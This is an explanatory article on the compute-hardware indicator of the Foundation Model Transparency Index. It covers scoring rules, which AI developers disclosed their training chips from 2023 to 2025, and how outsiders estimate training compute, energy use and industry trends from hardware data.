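# The Compute Hardware Indicator of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

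## What the indicator asks and how it is scored

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), with colleagues at MIT and Princeton, launched it in October 2023 and published further editions in May 2024 and December 2025. All three editions use the format set out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. The questions cover the resources that go into a model (data, labour, computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. The researchers score one flagship model per developer, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2023. Points depend only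 on disclosure, so a developer that reports using 100 chips scores the same as one that reports using 100,000.

One of the index's 100 indicators covers the chips a developer used to train its flagship model. It is called "Compute hardware" in the first two editions and "Compute hardware for final training run" in the 2025 edition.

### Chips, operations and hours

Training a large model consists mostly of an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Developers run these on accelerators, chips built to perform many such operations in parallel. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the A100, H100 and H800. Google makes its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Huawei makes the Ascend line.

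Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model; the index's sample answer is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because they wait for data and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Chip-hours (GPU-hours, where the chips are GPUs) are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran, so 100 GPUs running for ten hours make 1,000 GPU-hours. Calculating training compute from the number of chips also requires their speed, the running time and the utilisation.

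### The wording and the scoring notes

The 2023 question is whether "the amount and type of hardware" is disclosed for "the primary hardware used to build the model". In their notes for scorers, Bommasani and colleagues write that "the number and type of GPUs or TPUs used to train the model" is enough in most cases. The number must be precise to at least one significant figure, as in "800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs".

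One significant figure is a loose standard. A developer with 760 or 840 chips may report 800, and one with 1,400 may report 1,000, which understates the cluster by more than a quarter.

Two kinds of answer fail. Scorers withhold the point if a developer names the hardware it generally uses without tying it to the model in question. They also withhold it if the developer names the hardware but gives no amount. Silence about the interconnect, the links that join the chips into one machine, costs nothing. Four invented answers show how this works:

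- "We trained the model on 800 H100s" earns the point.
- "We trained the model on H100s" earns nothing, because it has no number.
- "Our models train on TPUs" fails twice over. It describes the company's habits and not this model's training run, and it has no number either.
- "Training took 800,000 H100 GPU-hours" also earns nothing by the letter of the notes, which call for a number of hardware units. A cluster of 800 chips would reach that total in 1,000 hours, and a cluster of 8,000 would reach it in 100.

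The last case is harder if the developer also gives the length of the run, because dividing chip-hours by hours gives the number of chips if every chip ran the whole time. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, from the 2025 edition, IBM reports 832,102 H100 GPU-hours over 120 days, which works out to about 289 chips, but it reports 768 chips. The number of chips therefore adds information even when a developer publishes its chip-hours and the length of the run.

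IBM's entry also suggests that scorers apply the "given model" condition somewhat loosely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship, but IBM earned the point with a chip count for Granite 3.0 8B, an earlier model in the same family.

Each 2023 indicator comes with two references that, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index's repository, "speak to its importance". For the hardware indicator, they are *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022), which traces the growth of training compute across notable systems, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), which studies how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Both papers are about training compute, which suggests that the index's designers wanted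 chip counts mainly as a way to estimate it.

### The other compute indicators

The hardware indicator was one of seven compute indicators in 2023 and 2024 and one of nine in 2025.

| 2023 and 2024 | 2025 | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Compute usage | Compute usage for final training run | Total FLOP; from 2025 also the method of measurement |
| – | Compute usage including R&D | Total FLOP with experiments included |
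| Development duration | Development duration for final training run | Weeks, days or hours; from 2025 also chip-hours and chip type |
| Compute hardware | Compute hardware for final training run | Number and type of chips |
| Hardware owner | Compute provider | Name of the owner or provider, such as a cloud company |
| Energy usage | Energy usage for final training run | Megawatt-hours; from 2025 also the method |
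| Carbon emissions | Carbon emissions for final training run | Tons of CO2; from 2025 also the method |
| Broader environmental impact | – | A discussion of other effects, such as water use |
| – | Water usage for final training run | Megalitres of clean water, with the method |
| – | Internal compute allocation | Compute given to each team |

The FLOP figure lets outsiders compare models trained on different chips, but it is easy to get wrong. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the scorers accepted "240TFLOPs" as the training compute of an earlier Granite model. One A100 could do 240 trillion operations in less than a second, so the figure makes sense only as a speed, or apparently as two speeds added together. IBM had also disclosed 256 A100s and 2,208 hours of training, so the true total must be vastly larger. Outsiders can therefore use hardware data to check the FLOP figure, and they can't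 assume that a figure is plausible because it earned a point on the index.

Even a correct FLOP figure may leave out some of the chips' work. The sample answers for the 2025 FLOP indicators refer developers to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Issue Brief* excludes operations that a developer repeats only to save memory, as well as the training of versions that it later discards. The chips still perform the repeated operations, so their hours include that time.

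Multiplying the number of machines by how long they ran gives total machine time, and the provider's name shows whose machines they were. Developers can estimate energy use and carbon emissions from chip data. IBM calculated its 2025 energy figure by multiplying GPU-hours by 700 watts per GPU and by 1.3 for the data centre's overhead. It then multiplied that energy by the average emissions per unit of US electricity to get its carbon figure. A developer that discloses its chip type and chip-hours has given outsiders most of what they need to estimate its energy use, whether or not it claims the energy point.

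The scorers treat each indicator separately. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, they gave DeepSeek-R1 the hardware and duration points but not the FLOP point, though they noted that the total could be estimated from the published GPU-hours. They did calculate the duration of initial training themselves, getting 55 days from the total GPU-hours and the time taken per trillion tokens of text. The difference seems to be that the 55 days follow from published figures alone, whereas a FLOP estimate also needs an assumption about how fast the chips actually ran.

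### Who scores, and from what information

In every edition, two members of the index team have independently scored each indicator for each company, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The company receives the draft scores and can contest them before publication. The source of the information used for scoring has changed between editions.

In 2023 the team searched for public information under a fixed protocol. All ten companies responded to their draft scores, and eight contested some of them. For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the questions and standards but asked companies to report on themselves, and 14 of the 19 they approached did so. A search takes a lot of work and can miss information, and companies know their own models best. Asking companies also gave them a chance to disclose new information,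 which is marked as new in the published reports.

Only seven of 23 companies agreed to write a report in 2025. The team prepared reports from public sources for six more (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), and ran an AI agent in parallel to catch what people overlooked. For each company, the agent found extra information on at most one indicator in the group that includes chips, and it missed information the team had found on as many as eight. Wan and colleagues think the agent did poorly on this group because such facts are deep inside a few documents, such as model cards, that need close reading.

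A zero on the hardware indicator means something different in each edition. In 2023 it means that the team found no adequate public chip count. In 2024 it means that the team asked the company and got no adequate answer. In 2025 it can mean either, although the six companies that wrote no report received their draft scores and had a chance to reply.

The two scorers agreed on 85.2% of scores in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025. These rates cover all 100 indicators, and they somewhat overstate the scorers' reliability because two people with similar habits would agree on at least half of yes-or-no scores by chance. The hardware indicator is probably among the easier ones to agree on, since the scorers are looking for a number and the name of a chip. The exchange with companies can change scores considerably. In 2025, the average total rose by 9.71 points between the draft and the final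 version.

### What changed in 2025

Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index for the third edition. Of its 100 indicators, 55 are new and only nine are unchanged. The hardware indicator barely changed. Its question and notes, which Stanford CRFM reprints in IBM's scored report, match those of 2023 word for word. The third edition gives it a longer name and adds a sample answer, "Our model was trained using 1000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs."

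The new name is part of a wider effort to separate the final training run from the experiments before it. It does not quite match the old question, which still refers to hardware used "to build the model", and the notes do not define where a final run begins. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training its earlier V3 model further, and the scorers recorded the chips for both steps.

The revision of the duration indicator matters more to readers interested in chips. Since 2025, that indicator has required developers to report chip-hours and the type of chip as well as the length of the run. A company can now disclose its type of chip under duration and still score zero on hardware because it hasn't disclosed how many chips it used.

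The 2025 edition also introduced a rule for information that a developer does not have. For example, a company that rents its computing power may not know how much electricity the data centre used. Wan and colleagues now award the point on several indicators if the developer says that it lacks the information and names the party it relies on to provide it. They generally also award the point when a contract forbids disclosure, if the developer is clear about that obligation.

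Among the compute indicators, only the notes for energy, carbon and water include the clause on missing information, so in 2025 a developer could earn those points with an explanation instead of a number. The hardware notes have no such clause, so an answer without a number fails. This seems reasonable, since a customer that rents accelerators ordinarily knows how many it ordered, even if it doesn't know how much electricity they used. It is less clear whether the exception for contracts applies to hardware. Wan and colleagues state it in general terms, and a developer whose cloud provider forbids it to reveal the size of a cluster could try to invoke it.

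## How often developers disclose their training chips

In the December 2025 edition, four of 13 developers earned the hardware point: AI21 Labs (an Israeli company that builds language models), DeepSeek, IBM and Writer (an American company that sells AI systems to businesses). The count follows from the scores that Wan and colleagues give for the nine compute indicators as a group. Nine developers scored above zero on these indicators and nine named their compute provider, so every developer with any compute points had the provider point. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI had no other compute points, and Meta had only one other, for carbon emissions.

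Only four developers disclosed their training hardware, but that is the second-highest count among the nine compute indicators, after the provider indicator. Three disclosed the duration of the final training run, and three disclosed carbon emissions. Only IBM and Writer disclosed total FLOP, energy or water use.

| Edition | Developers scored | Developers that earned the hardware point |
|---|---|---|
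| October 2023 | 10 | At most six, from among Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI |
| May 2024 | 14 | IBM and probably several others |
| December 2025 | 13 | Four: AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM and Writer |

The 2023 figure is an upper limit. In that edition, Bommasani and colleagues gave AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Inflection none of the seven compute points, so only the other six developers could have earned the one for hardware. OpenAI probably didn't, since it had only one compute point and said in its technical report on GPT-4 that it would give no details about hardware.

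IBM's report for 2024 listed 256 A100s, which meets the indicator's requirement to state the number and type of chips. According to Wan and colleagues, several other companies that year disclosed for the first time the FLOP and hardware used to train their flagship models.

In July 2026, the December 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's website. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper by Wan and colleagues in 2026, so a citation with that date refers to the same scores.

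### What the developers disclosed

IBM earned the point by disclosing that it used 768 H100s to train Granite 3.0 8B. It also told Stanford CRFM that it used 256 H100s for Granite 4.0 Tiny and 1,024 for Granite 4.0 Small, both newer models.

DeepSeek wrote no report for the index, but its research papers contained enough information about its training chips. Stanford CRFM credits it with 2,048 H800s for training V3, based on the V3 technical report, and 512 H800s for the further training that produced R1, based on DeepSeek's article on R1 in *Nature*.

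AI21 Labs was less precise. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the company says it trained its Jamba model on A100s, H100s and fourth-generation TPUs. It used about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40 between NVIDIA and Google, or about 900 NVIDIA chips and 600 TPUs. The scorers accepted this even though AI21 didn't say how many of the NVIDIA chips were A100s and how many were the much faster H100s. The company also didn't disclose the length of the run or the total FLOP, so outsiders can't calculate the training compute from its chip count.

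Meta disclosed the type of chip it used to train Llama 4 but not the number. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the company gives 7.38 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 4, with 5.0 million for the Scout version and 2.38 million for Maverick. The report uses this figure as the answer to four indicators, and it failed on all of them because it includes no total in FLOP, no calendar time and no number of chips. The scorers wrote in their note on hardware that Meta provided neither the number nor the type. They seem to be wrong about the type, since Meta named the 80-gigabyte H100, but the missing number is enough to lose the point.

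Meta's GPU-hours would fit about 3,400 chips running for 90 days or about 10,000 running for 30.

The comparison shows a weakness in yes-or-no scoring. Meta's answer is more useful than AI21's for learning how much computation went into a model, but the indicator rewards only information about the size of the cluster, which AI21's answer covers better. Meta could have earned the point by adding one number.

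### Changes between editions

Average scores on the whole index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The hardware scores may not reflect the same trend, because the companies, their flagship models and the method of reporting all changed over those years, and each change affects how many developers earn the point.

The cleanest comparison covers the six companies that the researchers scored in all three editions.

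| Developer | Compute points in 2023 (of 7) | Compute points in 2025 (of 9) | Hardware point in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Amazon | 0 | 1 | No |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | No |
| Google | 1 | 1 | No |
| Meta | 4 | 2 | No |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | No |

AI21 Labs improved on hardware, since it had no compute points in 2023. Amazon and Anthropic had no hardware point in either year. Meta disclosed less about compute even though the number of compute indicators grew. If its four compute points in 2023 included the one for hardware, it has since lost that point.

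Score changes between 2023 and 2024 are harder to interpret for developers that were assessed on a new flagship model. Bommasani and colleagues scored AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI on the same models in both years (Jurassic-2, Llama 2 and GPT-4), so any change in their scores must come from disclosure or from the new method of reporting. AI21's total rose by 50 points in seven months, while OpenAI's rose by one.

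All nine companies that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions had a new flagship by 2025. A company's score can therefore fall because it didn't publish the facts about its new model, even though the facts about the old one remain public. AI21, for example, disclosed 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute in 2024, along with energy and carbon figures, but disclosed none of these for Jamba 1.6. Wan and colleagues treat this as a direct regression, and it is one for readers who want to follow the industry's current models, even though AI21 did disclose its number of chips.

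The set of companies also changed. Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI, and a group made up of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow left after 2024. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined, and of these only DeepSeek earned the hardware point. The newcomers barely affected the overall rate, which was four of 13 with them and three of nine without them. The departures may have affected it more, because all but Aleph Alpha had been scored on models with open weights, which anyone can download, and developers of open models tend to disclose more about how they built them.

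Lower participation in reporting may also explain part of the difference. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, when both scored zero on compute. A company that doesn't write a report misses an easy chance to disclose something new. But this can't explain the zeros of Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all wrote reports in 2025, were asked the hardware question, and still gave no chip count that met the standard.

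The fall in average scores is therefore weaker evidence of a general decline in chip disclosure than it seems. There is much stronger evidence that the largest American developers withheld the number of chips they used, at least in 2025.

### Which developers disclose

Three of the five developers with open models (AI21 Labs, DeepSeek and IBM) earned the hardware point in 2025, compared with one of the eight with closed models (Writer). The other two open developers, Alibaba and Meta, released their models' weights without giving a chip count.

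Disclosure differs even more sharply by business model. Wan and colleagues class AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer as focused on business customers, and all of them except Amazon earned the point. Among the other nine developers, only DeepSeek did. Business customers may ask more questions about how a supplier built its product, although the index contains no direct evidence that they ask about chips. With only 13 companies, these proportions would also change considerably if one or two companies made a different choice about disclosure.

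None of the five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 edition (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the hardware point. More broadly, Wan and colleagues compared their results with estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, and found that developers are most opaque about the models thought to have used the most compute.

The known clusters are fairly small, with 768 chips at IBM, about 1,500 at AI21 and 2,048 at DeepSeek. Writer told the index team that it spent around $6 million on compute. At $2.25 per H100-hour, the market price IBM assumed for its own costs, this would buy about 2.7 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3, and Meta used 7.38 million for Llama 4. Readers can therefore learn little about the largest training runs from the chip counts that developers disclose.

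### Reasons for withholding

Developers seldom give a separate reason for keeping the number of chips secret. They usually give reasons that cover a whole group of technical facts. OpenAI's statement on GPT-4 listed hardware with the model's size, architecture, training data and training compute. Bommasani and colleagues describe the industry's usual arguments that the information is proprietary and that publishing it would hurt the company's market position and could endanger society.

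Wan and colleagues suggest a reason specific to compute. Companies have invested so heavily in computing infrastructure that they may see it as a main advantage over competitors and deliberately keep quiet about it. This interpretation is plausible because a chip count shows roughly how much a company can spend on one model, and repeated counts would show how quickly its resources are growing.

The security argument looks weaker for chips. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security to justify not disclosing some indicators. Yet both companies describe how they protect their model weights from theft, which would seem more useful to an attacker than information about chips. A chip count rounded to one significant figure, with no location or network design, would give an attacker little useful information.

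Some companies declined to take part in the 2025 edition. One told the index team that it was too busy to write a report, and another that it didn't consider itself an AI developer. A third argued that this type of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses. That argument is hard to accept because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

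The main evidence against the commercial argument comes from the companies that disclose their chips. Writer sells access to a closed model in competition with much larger companies, and it earned all nine compute points. AI21 refused to name its data suppliers because its contracts forbid it, but it named its chips and both of its cloud providers, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, so contracts with cloud companies evidently don't always prevent disclosure.

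Wan and colleagues conclude that market pressure alone can't explain such large differences, and that each company's own choice must play a major part. That seems right for small and medium-sized developers. It is less convincing for the leading American companies, because AI21, IBM and Writer may have less to lose from disclosure. DeepSeek is better evidence for the conclusion, because it competed with the leading American companies and still published exact chip counts for both V3 and R1.

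### The Hugging Face audit

The index covers only a dozen or so companies. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, June 2026) covers a much larger sample, the 4,000 most downloaded models as of early May 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. To the researchers' knowledge, it is the first systematic study of how often developers of open models disclose their training hardware.

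For each model, the researchers collected up to three sources: the model card (the page that describes the model), the linked research paper and the GitHub code repository. A program then searched each source for signs of 14 chip makers. Seven were mostly American, including NVIDIA, AMD and Google, and the other seven were Chinese, including Huawei and Baidu.

The program ranked signs by strength. Strong signs were mostly the names of software tied to one maker's chips, such as CUDA, which programmers use to run code on NVIDIA GPUs. One strong sign could be enough for the program to decide. Names of particular chips, such as A100 or H100, counted as medium-strength signs. When the program found only weaker signs, it had a language model decide.

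Ríos and colleagues found signs of NVIDIA hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%. They found no sign of any hardware maker for at least 40%, so at most about 19% had signs of other makers only.

These figures contain errors in both directions. The program could miss real disclosures because it didn't track Cerebras or SambaNova, two American chip makers whose hardware developers have used to train public models, and because, as Ríos and colleagues note, some information appears only in Chinese-language announcements. It could also count a repository as disclosing training hardware when the repository mentions CUDA only because the finished model runs on NVIDIA chips. Some other signs on the list have the same problem, such as Apple's software for running models on Macs and Qualcomm's Snapdragon, a phone processor. They are better evidence of where people use a model than of where its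 developer trained it. The share of models whose developers actually state their training hardware could therefore be well below 60%.

Disclosure is no more common for closed models. Ríos and colleagues report that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for 38% of the closed ones. They add that the share of these developers that report it themselves must be lower, presumably because Epoch AI also draws on other sources.

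Public sources link both OpenAI and Anthropic to NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. But according to Ríos and colleagues, neither company discloses which hardware it used for which model, or in what proportions. The index awards no points for general information about a company's chips.

DeepSeek's disclosure may also have changed since the index scored it. Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained its newer V4 model on a mix of NVIDIA and Huawei chips, but they found no mention of Huawei chips as training hardware in its model cards or technical reports. If the reports are accurate, DeepSeek now discloses less about its hardware than it did for V3, at a time when US export controls have made a Chinese developer's choice of chips politically sensitive.

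### Why the rates are not comparable

The audit's figure for open models (up to 60%) and the index's figure for major developers (31%) measure different things, so they don't show that hardware is disclosed more often for open models.

The audit checks only who made the chips, whereas the index requires both their type and number. Meta's model card for Llama 4 names the H100, which is enough for the audit to record NVIDIA, but Meta scored zero on the index because it didn't say how many chips it used. If the index required only the maker, at least five of the 13 developers in 2025 would have passed instead of four.

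This difference reflects the purpose of each project. Ríos and colleagues want to know which suppliers AI developers depend on, and whether a model behaves differently when it moves from one maker's chips to another's. Its behavior can change partly because different chips add numbers in different orders, and the small rounding errors build up over a long calculation. For these questions, the maker matters more than the number of chips, but estimating training compute requires the chip count or the chip-hours.

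The samples differ as well. The index counts one flagship model per company, and most of the companies in the 2025 edition keep their flagship closed. The audit counts every widely downloaded model separately, so a developer with 50 such models has 50 times the weight of a developer with one. Widely downloaded models also tend to be small enough for people to run on their own machines, and the largest training runs rarely produce models that small.

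Epoch AI's 38% covers notable closed models, which makes it closer to the index in one respect, but it counts models instead of companies and doesn't require a chip count from the developer. Of the eight companies with closed flagship models in the 2025 index, only Writer (about 13%) met the index's stricter standard.

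## Calculating training compute from hardware data

The number of chips is the first of four numbers in the formula for training compute:

Training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

A developer that publishes chip-hours has supplied the chip count and training time as a single figure. Chip makers publish peak speeds, which depend on how the chip stores numbers. An H100, for example, can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit ones. Utilisation is the hardest number to find. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the group's database, lists a chip count for 860 of 3,731 models, a training time for 558 and a utilisation figure for only 63.

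The worked example in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the database's methods guide, is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older NVIDIA GPU). It didn't give the number format, so Epoch AI assumes 16-bit, at which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s. It also assumes 30% utilisation, the low end of the 30–50% that it considers typical of large training runs:

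2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22. The calculation never uses the number of GPUs, because the chip-days already include it.

### What a chip count leaves open

A developer that reports training a model on 800 H100s earns the index's hardware point. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 800 of them perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 30 days and about 2.5 × 10^24 in 90 days. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart unless they know how long training took. Meta earned no point for reporting Llama 4's GPU-hours, although training compute can be estimated from them.

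An outsider could guess the duration. If the run lasted between 30 and 120 days at 30–50% utilisation, the 800 chips performed between 6 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is still useful, though it spans a sevenfold range. Even with a published duration, the estimate can be wrong. Multiplying IBM's 768 chips by the full 120 days of its run gives far more GPU-hours than IBM reported, and would overstate its training compute by a factor of 2.7.

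The number and type of chips are enough to calculate a cluster's peak power draw. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated power (700 watts for an H100), by 1.82 for the rest of the server, and by 1.08 for cooling and other overhead in a 2025 data centre. For 800 H100s this comes to about 1.1 megawatts. Calculating energy use also requires the running time, and the result depends on the overhead assumed. IBM allowed 910 watts per H100 in its energy calculation, whereas Epoch AI's formula gives 1,376, so one developer could report about 50% more energy than another for an identical run.

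### A test on Llama 4

Llama 4 is a good test because Meta published enough to calculate its training compute in two independent ways, by using the hardware formula and by counting the operations that the model's design requires. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens.

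Both Llama 4 models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so the calculation uses only the parameters active for each token. The inputs come from Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces. The card's emissions figures are proportional to its GPU-hours, so a misprint in the hours is unlikely.

| | Scout | Maverick |
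|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU-hours | 5.0 million | 2.38 million |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion |
| Training tokens | About 40 trillion | About 22 trillion |
| Compute from hardware, at 30–50% utilisation | 5.3–8.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.5–4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute from counting operations | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Utilisation at which the two agree | 23% | 26% |

The GPU-hours need to be split by model, because using the combined 7.38 million would triple the hardware-based estimate of Maverick's training compute. The scorers at Stanford CRFM recorded 22 trillion tokens as the size of Meta's training data, which suggests they treated Maverick as the flagship.

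The hardware estimates are higher for both models, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 for Scout and 1.1 to 1.9 for Maverick. The table uses the H100's 16-bit speed, and these factors double at the 8-bit speed. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of the models, says that the company used 8-bit training, but gives a speed only for Behemoth, a much larger model in the same family. If Scout and Maverick also trained entirely in 8-bit, their utilisation by this count was only 11–13%.

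Low utilisation is probably a large part of the explanation. Behemoth ran at 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, about 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* makes the same calculation and attributes the low figure to the difficulty of training mixtures of experts. These models have to send tokens back and forth between chips that hold different experts, and the chips sit idle during the transfers.

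The operation count may also be too low, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in a text, which grows with the text's length. Meta trained Scout on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, and this may be why Scout needed about 16% more GPU time per token than Maverick, which has the same number of active parameters.

Meta also trained Maverick on Behemoth's predictions. It got most of these while training Behemoth, but had to run Behemoth separately on some new data. Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, so one prediction from it takes more than five times as many operations as training Maverick on the same token. If Meta ran Behemoth separately for 5% of Maverick's tokens, that would add 28% to the operation count. Meta doesn't say whether its GPU-hours include this work.

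### When developers publish less

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually require a guess about utilisation. The guess is more reliable for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, a dense model, Epoch AI calculates 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from 1.7 million A100-hours at an assumed 40% utilisation, and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, only 9% more, by counting operations.

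The largest developers often publish neither kind of data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. Without these figures, operation counting is impossible, and so is the hardware formula unless the missing numbers leak.

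Epoch AI labels each record in its database by how far off it might be, with 90% confidence:

- "Confident" means within a factor of 3. Estimates that only require a guess about utilisation usually belong here, and on this standard the Llama 4 gap is unremarkable.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week on one V100 but no number format, which could change the answer by a factor of four.
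- "Speculative" means within a factor of about 31. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example, because it had to estimate the chips and the duration from secondhand reports.

When Epoch AI lacks even secondhand reports, it infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve relating scores to compute, then finds the compute that matches the model's score on that curve. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the true figures for several models and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

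The method assumes that a given amount of training compute produces about the same performance in the model being estimated as in models whose compute is known. Training methods keep improving, so the method can overestimate a newer model's compute. Epoch AI declined to use it on Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. Epoch AI also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which score higher partly because they do more computation when answering.

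Researchers can't use these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a particular relationship between the two. The models would fall near the assumed curve even if the real relationship were different. Epoch AI records the method behind each estimate so that researchers can filter these models out.

Much of what outsiders know about the biggest models comes from these methods. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It took only one figure, for Inflection-2, directly from the developer, and relied on estimates or inference for the other 32. Seven of the estimates, including the one for Llama 3.1 405B, come from parameter counts and dataset sizes. Others come from more unusual evidence, such as the cost of training and a cloud company's GPU prices, which Epoch AI used to work backwards to a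 figure for Mistral Large. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no figure and inferred only that they were probably above the threshold.

### Trends and forecasts

Forecasters use these figures to measure how fast AI developers are scaling up and to project when they might run into limits on money, chips or electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four- to sixfold), which means it doubles every 5.2 months.

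Training costs have grown 3.5-fold per year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% per year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2-fold growth per year, close to the growth in compute, although the periods don't match exactly.

Unlike a FLOP total, chip counts help forecasters tell whether compute is growing because developers use more chips, buy faster ones, or train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On that trend, developers would reach the limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference with larger clusters, but forecasters need to know the size of the clusters to see whether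 they do.

The same data support forecasts of how many models will exceed a given amount of compute. Epoch AI bases its projections to 2030 on investment in the largest training run, the number of new models per year, and how many of them come close to the largest.

The compute of leading models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, so a threefold error in one estimate barely changes the overall trend. Errors that all go in the same direction would distort the trend more, and benchmark-based estimates could produce them if they consistently overstate the compute of newer models. Comparisons between a few developers are also more sensitive to errors. Stanford HAI finds that American models use more compute than Chinese ones, but adds that it can't fully substantiate this for recent years because the American developers haven't reported their training compute.

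### Data centres and chip sales

Researchers can also estimate computing power without the developers' help. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold per year since 2024, and that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power, nearly a thousand times the demand of the 800-chip cluster above. Such estimates are possible even where disclosure is poor. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Our latest work* that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

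These figures are also estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data explains that companies don't disclose exact sales for most chips and periods. For NVIDIA and AMD, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue. It is most confident in its NVIDIA figures, which it can check against NVIDIA's own statements about shipments, and least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips.

Even perfect figures for a data centre would give only an upper limit on the compute used in a training run there. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, all of Colossus 2 could do that much computation in about ten days, and nine times as much in 90 days. An outsider who knows only the site's capacity can't tell whether its owner trained one very large model there, trained several smaller ones, or used most of the chips to serve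 customers.

Company spending narrows the estimate somewhat. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, but that total doesn't show how much went into any one model. Data on chip sales and data centre capacity can replace disclosure fairly well for estimating the industry's total resources, and the capacity of the largest sites limits how big a training run could be. Outsiders still need the developer's numbers or a leak to determine a particular model's training compute.

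### What the final training run omits

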